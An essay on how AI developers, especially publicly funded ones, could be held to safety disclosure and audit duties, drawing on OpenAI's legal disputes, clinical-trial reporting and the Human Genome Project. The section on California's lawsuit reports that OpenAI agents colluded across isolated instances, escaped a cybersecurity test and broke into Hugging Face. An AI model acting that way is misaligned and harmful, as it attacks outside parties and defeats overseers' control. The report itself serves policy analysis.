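A private company in the United States can keep its accounts from the public. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares on the stock market (AP, 2026). If it goes ahead, securities law will require it to publish far more than its charitable status ever has, and investors will be able to sue if it misleads them. But these duties protect investors, and a near miss in a laboratory may never affect the share price, so OpenAI might not have to disclose it.

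California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, whoever owns them, to make safety disclosures that neither charity law nor securities law requires. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had promised. Whether or not the group is right, it could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had made a public promise that may be enforceable under the law.

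According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. SB 53's penalties apply to this framework, which is narrower than the company's older voluntary one. In the older framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers, while in the newer one it says only that it "may" seek their input.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued as a donor, saying OpenAI had betrayed the charity he had funded. He wanted up to $150 billion moved to the foundation, Altman and OpenAI's president removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026). In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury in Oakland took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

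The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The verdict did not settle that argument or approve the restructuring.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is for a donor to police a charity that changes gradually. Musk had three years to sue, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to the Daily Journal. Donors may have little evidence of a breach when the first small changes happen, but they may miss the deadline if they wait for more.

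Musk also owns a rival AI company, so he was not a neutral defender of the charity. But both Kolter's testimony about the delays and Taylor's description of the foundation come from this trial. The public learned more about the safety committee from the lawsuit than from anything OpenAI was required to publish.

### The dismissed safety researchers

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

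Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

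An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation or the messages. Employees who sincerely care about safety can still leak secrets, and a company can enforce a real policy selectively.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). An ordinary company might not have a committee with a duty to a charitable mission. The agreement with California gives this committee authority over safety practices and models, but contains no protection for staff who bring it bad news. The committee depends on those staff, especially if it has no staff of its own.

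On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR and three other outside groups would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot is much closer to an independent audit than anything the two states asked for, but it is voluntary and OpenAI chose the assessors.

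### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On the same day, California sued the foundation and the company over the incident that METR had investigated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and around 700 joined the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

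The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

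Bonta, who negotiated the agreement with the charity, brought the suit under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint's title page cites no charity law, and the state could have brought the same claims against a developer that no charity controls. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that an investigation by 42 state attorneys general also focuses mainly on consumer issues, covering user safety, data practices and child protection.

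The charity's control didn't prevent the break-in. It's harder to say whether the safety committee failed, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what the committee had been told. Its power to halt a release didn't help, because the agents escaped during testing. Its wider authority over how the company develops models would have covered the tests, but its part-time directors could have used that authority only if they knew about the tests.

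The subpoenas also suggest that regular meetings with the state did not give Bonta the facts he wanted. He can ask a court for civil penalties. An ordinary company would pay these with its shareholders' money, but because the foundation is also a defendant, some of the money could come from funds it holds for charity.

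## Disclosure duties in clinical trials and the Human Genome Project

California's AI safety law took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well AI developers obey a legal duty to disclose. Medical researchers in the United States have had such a duty since 2007, and the Human Genome Project's laboratories had one with much shorter deadlines from the late 1990s. In both fields, public and nonprofit researchers worked alongside companies, and outsiders have measured some of the effects of these duties.

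### The duty to post trial results

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Researchers often leave disappointing trials unpublished, so a doctor who reads only the published ones gets too favorable a view of a drug. A 2007 law requires whoever is responsible for certain trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the primary completion date, usually the day the last participant is checked for the trial's main outcome. The duty covers good and bad results, whether or not the product is approved, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). It applies to most trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not to the earliest-stage ones.

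Drug companies and universities have the same duty under this law. HHS OIG's *NIH-Funded Clinical Trials Reported to ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that NIH, the federal funder of medical research, goes further and requires researchers to report results from every clinical trial it funds. Publicly funded medical research therefore already has a stricter disclosure duty than private research, at least on paper.

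For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered, which made it hard to tell who was breaking it. The health department settled the matter with a detailed rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

### Who reported on time

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, Oxford researchers DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) screened all 316,342 trials listed on the register in September 2019. They applied the rule's criteria, excluded trials that had official permission to delay or whose status was unclear, and identified 4,209 that should have reported results.

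A later, smaller audit by the health department's inspector general, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial...* (HHS OIG, 2022), covered all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. The audit summary gives the number of trials whose results were submitted on time and the number submitted late, and Endpoints News' *HHS inspector general* gives the number never submitted.

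| Results | All trials due by September 2019 | NIH-funded trials due in 2019 or 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 (40.9%) | 35 (48.6%) |
| Submitted late | 964 (22.9%) | 12 (16.7%) |
| Not submitted | 1,523 (36.2%) | 25 (34.7%) |
| Total | 4,209 | 72 |

Even with NIH's extra conditions, fewer than half of its trials met the deadline. The gap of about eight points isn't good evidence that those conditions helped, because the two columns cover different periods and 72 trials is a small number.

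After adjusting for the type of trial, its location and the sponsor's experience, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other non-industry sponsors outside the federal government. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if a university had a 30% chance of meeting the deadline, a company running a similar trial would have a chance of about 57%. The federal government, which set the deadline, had the worst record, with only 31.4% of its 194 trials reported on time.

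Experience made an even bigger difference. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of complying with the disclosure rules as the smallest sponsors. A university that runs one or two trials may have nobody who knows the rules, and the same could easily be true of a university that builds one AI model.

Companies did worse in one respect, as they were more likely than other sponsors to leave an overdue trial unreported. Universities often reported late rather than not at all.

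*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities, with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Only 46% had summary results in a register, but 69% had a journal article, and within five years researchers had reported 81% of the trials in some form. Not all of these trials were legally required to report results. Still, academics seem to have been fairly willing to disclose their results when they could do so in journal articles, which advance their careers. A funder that wants standard safety reports from university AI labs should expect them to write a paper first and submit the standard report later, if at all.

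The standard tables in a clinical trial register are often more complete than the journal article about the same trial, according to earlier research that DeVito and colleagues cite.

### Staff, and penalties that never came

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing bad results. But Wicks and Clissold (2026), who are lawyers in the field, write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it was. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists.

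The Oxford figures fit the lawyers' explanation better for universities, since inexperienced sponsors did much worse. Half the trials had 57 participants or fewer, and a small team may have moved on to other work by the time the report is due. Makary's explanation is more plausible for the companies that never reported at all, though the figures can't establish a motive. If staffing is the main problem, money for staff should help. In a comment the University of Oxford published about the study, an outside expert recommended dedicated staff and a senior "transparency officer" to help researchers report.

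The other likely cause is that nobody expected a penalty. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record that the agency had fined anyone. When they asked, an FDA official replied that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance.

The size of the fine may be part of the problem. At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, a full year of fines would come to

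365 × $12,103 ≈ $4.4 million.

It's hard to imagine an official demanding such a large penalty from a hospital doctor over a trial with 57 patients. A smaller penalty that the agency was willing to impose would probably have done more good.

Campaigners later petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. The agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It sent 232 of these warnings between 2013 and April 2026. A July 2026 copy of the agency's list of formal notices, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed eight entries since 2021 and listed no fine for any of them. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

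NIH could impose a more proportionate penalty by refusing new grants to researchers who hadn't reported their last trial. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results* lists the loss of government grants among the possible sanctions. But HHS OIG found that NIH took limited enforcement action and kept funding new research by people who hadn't submitted results. NIH agreed to improve, and by March 2023 HHS OIG had marked all three of its audit recommendations as implemented. That confirms that NIH changed its procedures, but it doesn't show how many trials now report on time.

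In 2026 the FDA announced the newest official figure, that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register, compared with 36.2% in the Oxford study. This is only slightly encouraging. The two teams selected trials differently, so the improvement may not be real, and the FDA's figure counts a trial that reported three years late as a success. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of whom had run publicly funded trials.

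### Releasing DNA within a day

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to sequence all human DNA by 2005. NIH, a US government agency, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed that laboratories should put new human DNA sequences in a public database every day. The earlier American rule had allowed six months. In April 1997 the US genome institute, NHGRI, made the agreement a policy for its large sequencing laboratories, which had to release any assembled stretch of at least 2,000 DNA letters within 24 hours.

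Some scientists reasonably feared that hasty release would spread errors, and others that rivals would use their data to publish first. Several governments also had policies that encouraged patents. The release rule survived largely because the two main funders insisted on it, and other countries had to make exceptions to their own policies to stay in the project. Between 1998 and 2003, the project's leaders revised the terms to protect the laboratories' chance to publish their own analyses.

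Williams (2013) notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that a laboratory that ignored the rule could expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant. The sanction was modest, but it came from the laboratory's funders and was much more credible than a $4.4 million fine. How well it worked is less certain than for clinical trials. Maxson Jones and colleagues write only that the laboratories "presumably" met the 24-hour limit.

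The rule also became outdated quickly. It applied only after a laboratory had assembled a stretch of DNA, but a newer method broke a whole genome into random fragments and left the assembly until late in the project. A laboratory using that method could have withheld its data for a long time without breaking the rule. By the late 1990s NHGRI had recognised that its policy no longer covered everything. AI laws tied to a fixed amount of training computation could become outdated in the same way.

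### Did the duties slow the public project?

In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at that point, leaving its sequence incomplete, and the public project announced its completion in April 2003.

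The public project finished two years ahead of its original schedule while giving its data away. The disclosure duties may still have hindered it. Many observers credit competition from Celera for the faster schedule, and nobody can test how the project would have gone without the Bermuda rule.

Daily release of sequence data probably helped the Human Genome Project more than it hurt. Researchers who study *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, had developed the practice because it let them check each other's work and see who was doing what. A project spread over six countries needed that even more. UCSC Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* argues that hoarding data would have derailed it. Uploading a sequence also took fairly little work, since the laboratory had already produced it. A safety test of an AI model takes more, because someone has to design it,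 run it and read the answers.

The project's other unusual duty was to fund research on its own consequences. In 1988 James Watson, its first director at NIH, promised at a press conference to set aside some of the budget for this. The share for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993, while the Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, spent 3% of its own genome budget. By the end of fiscal year 1999, the two agencies had spent about $76 million on ELSI research (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*).

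Some scientists wanted that money for sequencing. If progress had depended only on money, giving up 5% of the budget would have cost a 13-year project about

0.05 × 13 years ≈ 8 months.

The actual delay was probably much shorter, since the project also depended on better machines and methods. The ethics researchers couldn't have delayed it in any other way, because nobody needed their permission to sequence anything.

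### An ethics programme without power

That lack of power was also the main criticism of the programme. It gave grants to academics, who wrote articles for other academics. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, wrote that the basic flaw in its design was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers.

Hanna's best example is a test for carriers of cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. Before doctors offered the test widely, the programme's working group wanted to know how people would cope with the results. In late 1991 eight institutions received $1 million for pilot studies, but companies were free to go ahead with the test in the meantime. By early 1993 the test had become cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down before the studies could inform it.

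The group also paid little attention to gene patents, which became the project's first big policy dispute. Some members had assumed other staff were handling commercial questions.

Lori Andrews, who chaired the group from 1995, later reported that Watson had said he wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is secondhand, and people who worked with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the research. But Andrews resigned in February 1996, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Its new director, Francis Collins, had vetoed the group's planned anthology on genetics and behaviour. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy needed limits because it wasn't a free-standing commission. The other members resigned after an outside review proposed replacing the group, and by 1997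 it had stopped advising the project.

The grants continued and did some good in the long run. Dolan and colleagues credit the research with helping to produce a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and better consent forms for DNA donors. Their review comes partly from a centre that the programme funds, and it's hard to show that the law wouldn't have passed without the research. Eighteen years is also a long time to wait for a safeguard. The 5% minimum still applies, and it provided $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

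### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera let anyone look at its data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. But the company banned redistribution and charged for fuller access. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities and nonprofits $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions rested on contracts, not patents, and they ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, which everyone knew would happen by 2003.

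The economist Heidi Williams used this to measure how such restrictions affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for a time. Williams first compared them with genes that the public project sequenced in the same year, 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

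This comparison could be unfair to Celera, because the public project had targeted some genes of known medical value, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 reduced the gap to about 20 to 30%.

Williams then compared each gene with itself, before and after it became public:

outcome = gene effect + year effect + β × Celera + error

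The outcome is, for example, the number of papers about a gene in a given year. The gene effect accounts for some genes always being more interesting than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all genes, such as a rise in research funding. "Celera" is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 afterwards, so β measures the effect of the restrictions. Williams found that they reduced the number of papers by about 0.11 per gene per year, a large drop because most genes attract few papers. They also made a gene 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait, a drop of about 22% from the average.

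The most convincing test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the earlier scientific literature didn't predict which genes came first. The two groups were therefore alike except that the later group stayed restricted for a year longer. Research on the later group picked up once its genes were public, but knowledge about them still lagged when the data ended. The results were consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of about a year of research.

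Williams estimates only how much Celera's restrictions held back research once the company had the data. This doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, and Williams doesn't claim that it would have been. If Celera's arrival sped up the public project, it may have advanced all genetic research by more than the restrictions delayed it.

### What carries over to AI models

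Williams's result is a good reason for a publicly funded AI developer to publish its data and methods without fees or licences. It is weaker evidence against delaying a release for safety tests, because Celera's customers faced charges and negotiations, while a university could give other researchers free access to a model during testing. But researchers might not make up all the time lost to a long delay.

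Trial reporting is harder to copy because it relies on each trial having a registered start and end. The register lists the sponsor and completion date, so DeVito and colleagues could write software that identifies sponsors who are late to report results and updates a public website daily. AI developers don't usually register training runs, and they may keep adjusting a model for months and release several versions. A public supercomputing centre could fill part of this gap, since it knows who receives computing time and when. It could publish an entry for each large run and require the developer to name its main safety tests in advance, as trial sponsors name their main outcomes. Developers would then find it harder to drop a test that went badly.

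The reporting deadline would also have to be shorter for AI models. Waiting a year after a trial ends is tolerable partly because regulators review a new drug before it goes on sale. Most AI models get no such review, and a safety report published a year after an open-weight release is too late to affect that release.

The Bermuda rule of daily release would work well for an AI project's training logs, lists of data sources, and many test results, but it would be reckless for the weights of a dangerous model. Someone who wants to misuse a genome sequence still needs a laboratory, where biosafety rules may apply, but a model can write working attack code for anyone who downloads it, or carry out the attack itself if connected to the right tools. Geneticists could also post a rough sequence and replace it with a better one later, which isn't possible with open weights.

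## Proposals for stricter duties, and the objections

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so any duty to test it has to apply before release. Among people who agree on that, some want public and nonprofit builders to have stricter duties than companies, some want the same duties for both, and some want looser duties for public and nonprofit builders. Others would base the duty only on how dangerous a model is, regardless of who paid for it.

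### Four positions

Tan and colleagues would ask more of public builders. They argue that a public funder can require access for auditors as a condition of funding, keep a copy of every version of a model, and separate the people who run the computers from the teams under evaluation. They also point out that developers make many decisions that affect safety while choosing data and pretraining, so an auditor who arrives just before release is too late to influence those decisions. A funder can send one much earlier. They think public projects could make very deep audits a baseline expectation, and they take their scale of depth from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

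*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that developers who infringe copyright or violate privacy should be treated the same whether or not they give the results away. Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas and used to be an in-house lawyer at Ai2, also argues that being unable to recall a dataset that contains someone's personal information shouldn't excuse a developer from liability. Atkinson would make one exception, a narrow safe harbour (a protection from liability) for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. A university that trained a model to study how models memorise text would be an obvious candidate, unless it sold access to the model. Most of the argument concerns copyright, privacy and contracts, but the same reasoning is easy to apply to safety tests.

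Groups that release models or support researchers tend to want lighter duties. The AI Alliance opposed New York's original bill partly because it expected the bill to end large open releases, and CASC, the association of academic computing centres, complained about extra paperwork in the National Science Foundation's proposed rules. Their best argument is that a risk report can take a lab with five staff nearly as long as a lab with 5,000, and the small lab might stop releasing models. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, concede that small startups unable to get through a basic audit might not launch their products.

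In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose basing duties on risk, with developers releasing an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The researchers found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for "open models" would treat very different models alike.

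Basing duties on risk makes the most sense for preventing harm, because a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack is no better off if the model came from a charity. But risk alone doesn't determine what a funder should require for the many public models that aren't dangerous.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues designed their four levels for companies with closed models near the state of the art. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

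| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through test access, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs and training data, and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
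| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of that, plus the chips and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a lab says it tested whether a model would help with biological weapons and found that it didn't. At level 1, the auditor reads the lab's account of its tests and runs some separate ones. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the lab's tests, checks the release records and confirms that the public is getting the same model. At level 3, the auditor watches important decisions as the lab makes them and checks its computing records for undisclosed training runs. At level 4, the auditor assumes the lab may be trying to cheat, so several independent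 teams inspect the hardware and try to defeat their own monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer near the frontier and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with large investments. Tan and colleagues suggest levels 3 and 4 as a baseline for public AI, but auditors can't yet provide either. If a funder required them in a grant this year, the recipient would either breach the grant or pretend to comply.

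Auditors could start sooner on fully open projects, which have already published their training data, code and checkpoints, than on a company that might hand these over only after months of negotiation. An auditor of Olmo would still need to interview staff, see the versions that failed and confirm that the published records are complete. Much of the rest of a company audit would be irrelevant, such as checking how well the lab protects its finished weights from theft.

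### Taxpayers' consent and public trust

One reason for a stricter rule for publicly funded builders is that taxpayers can't stop funding a builder they distrust. But the other people a model might hurt haven't consented either, whoever built it. Taxpayers' one extra complaint is that their money paid for the harm, and they can reasonably ask what it bought. That is a good reason for public builders to disclose more, but a weaker one for testing a public model more strictly than an identical private one.

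The argument from trust is that people are less wary of universities and charities. Atkinson gives the example of Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive that LAION used. Many websites that block OpenAI's crawlers allow Common Crawl's, even though any company can download its archive and train on it. Atkinson thinks the most likely reason is that few people have heard of Common Crawl, but suggests that its nonprofit status and emphasis on research may also contribute. If so, a nonprofit can collect material that website owners would refuse to give a company.

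A sceptic could reply that a clear warning would be cheaper than an audit, and that an official safety seal might make people trust a weak model too much. The Apertus team does warn users to test the model before deploying it, but people who use a city's chatbot will probably never see that warning. Trust is therefore a good reason for extra checks when a public body puts its name on a service, but a poor one when a university posts a model that only a few researchers will download.

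### Setting an example, and the state's conflict of interest

Some people would rather regulate companies than pay for public models. Tan and colleagues argue that governments should do both, because public projects can demonstrate good practice. Governments could start by disclosing their own algorithmic systems, which would make their demands for openness from companies more persuasive. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems.

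Companies still have little reason to copy a practice that takes time, especially from the makers of weaker models. Tests spread more easily than duties because a company can cheaply rerun published ones, such as those from the Apertus audit. Governments can also give companies a reason to run these tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require audits, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A government that audits its own models and buys only audited ones will probably influence companies more than one that relies on its example alone.

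The state's conflict of interest is the best reason to treat public builders differently. A government can be a model's funder, owner, customer and regulator at once. South Korea plans to buy shares in its frontier project, and the European Commission funds OpenEuroLLM while enforcing the AI Act. An official who has promoted a national model for two years may be reluctant to tell the minister that it has failed a safety test.

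One objection is that this calls for a more independent examiner, not harder tests. That seems right, but public builders won't get one by default, because their usual examiner works for the same government. They therefore need a rule that companies don't, requiring someone outside the funding department to do the checking. New York and Illinois have apparently done the opposite by leaving state agencies' own models out of their laws.

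### When governments regulate governments

Environmental law offers some evidence on how much this conflict matters. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same job under the same American rules. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

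A simple comparison would be unfair if, for example, public hospitals were in poorer places. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for local income and unemployment, the state, the year, earlier violations and features of each facility, such as whether it was a major source of pollution.

| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the Clean Air Act in a given year | 9% more likely (about 1 percentage point) | Yes |
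| High-priority Clean Air Act violations | 20% more likely (about 1 point) | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more (0.02 a year) | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more (0.18 a year) | Yes |
| Punitive action after a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely (about 5 points) | Yes |
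| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 points less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern through politics. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians or voters to pay for it. A regulator that fines a city takes money from the public it is supposed to protect, and it can't close the only water supply. This explanation is plausible, but the study measured violations and penalties and did not examine why managers and regulators acted as they did.

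The gaps are also small in absolute terms. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution comparison to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the variety of those facilities. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against concluding that governments should privatise these services. He instead suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

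Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson later got different results for water pollution. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their study of 2,515 facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act in six states from 1997 to 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but action against private facilities had no measurable effect. City sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but they faced enforcement more often and were better at filing their reports. Other government facilities broke the limits less often than private ones.

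Regulators are sometimes softer on public bodies, but public bodies can respond well when someone acts. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because an inspector can compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit, and no such limit exists for a chatbot. The studies also cover only government-owned facilities, so they may be a good guide to a national laboratory but of little use for a charity such as Ai2. Clinical trials are a closer parallel, and the federal government's own trials had the worst record of reporting on time.

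Fines are probably the wrong tool for a state-run AI lab, because the money would only move from one public budget to another. A funder can instead withhold its next payment, which is easier to do with an AI lab than with a water utility, where withholding money could interrupt the supply of drinking water.

### What an audit would cost

Suppose an audit costs $1 million, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for level 2. They stress that their estimates are very uncertain. For Ai2's $75 million award from the National Science Foundation, one audit would take

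$1 million ÷ $75 million ≈ 1.3%.

For a university group with a $5 million grant, it would take

$1 million ÷ $5 million = 20%.

The group would have to give up a fifth of its researchers or computing time. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws would spend 0.2% of one year's revenue, and the cost would be negligible for Google.

Builders that release a new model every year would need more than one audit. Five yearly audits would take 6.7% of Ai2's award and all of the $5 million grant. If a level 3 audit cost $3 million a year, five years would take $15 million, or 20% of Ai2's award. Those who want lighter duties are therefore right about small grants, and the deepest audits would be a serious burden even on one of the largest grants.

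The sums look very different if the funder pays from a separate budget. Imagine a research council with 100 grants of $5 million each. Auditing every project would cost $100 million, which is still 20% of the total. But if a quick screening found that only three projects were building models capable enough to need an audit, the council would spend

3 × $1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.6%.

The saving comes from choosing which projects to audit, which the council can do because it sees all 100. A single lab that has to pay for its own audit can't spread the cost.

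Paying for audits separately would also make the auditor more independent. Auditors who compete for a developer's business have a reason to go easy on it, and Brundage and colleagues compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best. A funder also has an interest in its projects succeeding, so it would be better to give the audit budget to a body that doesn't choose the grants.

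A shared testing service could cost less still. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. At that ratio, a service with ten technical staff would cost at most £6.6 million a year. If each of them could test five models a year, which allows about ten weeks for each model, the cost would be

£6.6 million ÷ 50 = £132,000 per model.

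The true figure might be lower, because the institute's budget also pays for research. For that price a builder would get a set of safety tests, not a full audit with staff interviews and a search of the records. But the service could lower the cost by reusing its tests, because designing good ones is a large part of the expense.

Public builders may have more trouble finding testers than paying for them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Public builders would compete with governments and the largest companies for their time, and a small university might wait months for an evaluation.

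### A graded standard

A funder could avoid most of these problems by asking more of builders as their models become more dangerous. Every builder would disclose basic facts. The funder would pay for safety tests of models above a set level of capability. If those tests found a dangerous ability, an independent reviewer would have to approve the release of the model's weights.

#### Disclosure for every model

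Before release, each builder would publish where its training data came from, what its filters removed, how much computing it used and how to report a problem. It would also list the safety tests it ran, with the results, and the common ones it skipped. For a student's small model, the whole disclosure might fit on one page.

Disclosure barely reduces openness, except for details that would expose someone's personal data or help a reader build a weapon. It might take a day for a small model and a few weeks for a large one with messy records. Small teams may miss the deadline, as they often do with clinical trials. The funder should therefore pay for someone to file the report, and should withhold a final payment until it arrives.

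A charity without public grants has no funder to enforce these duties. Charity regulators could enforce them instead, for example by adding a page about AI models to the annual return. They would notice if a charity left the page out, but they would be poor at judging its contents.

#### Funded tests above a capability level

Deciding which models to test is difficult. Brundage and colleagues would rather use capability than computing power, because capability is more closely related to the danger. Computing power is easier to measure, and builders can tell in advance whether a rule based on it applies to them. But the amount used in pretraining has become a worse guide, since developers now put more computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and into letting the finished model work on a problem for longer.

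A funder could avoid this problem by requiring a standard set of automated capability tests at the end of training and sending only the high scorers for full safety testing. Specialised models need their own criteria for full testing, because a biological model may score poorly on every general test and still be good at designing a virus. An official who understands the technology should also be able to exempt an obviously harmless model quickly.

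Testers would have to retrain an open model and then test it again, because retraining can weaken its safeguards even by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which standard tests often missed such changes.

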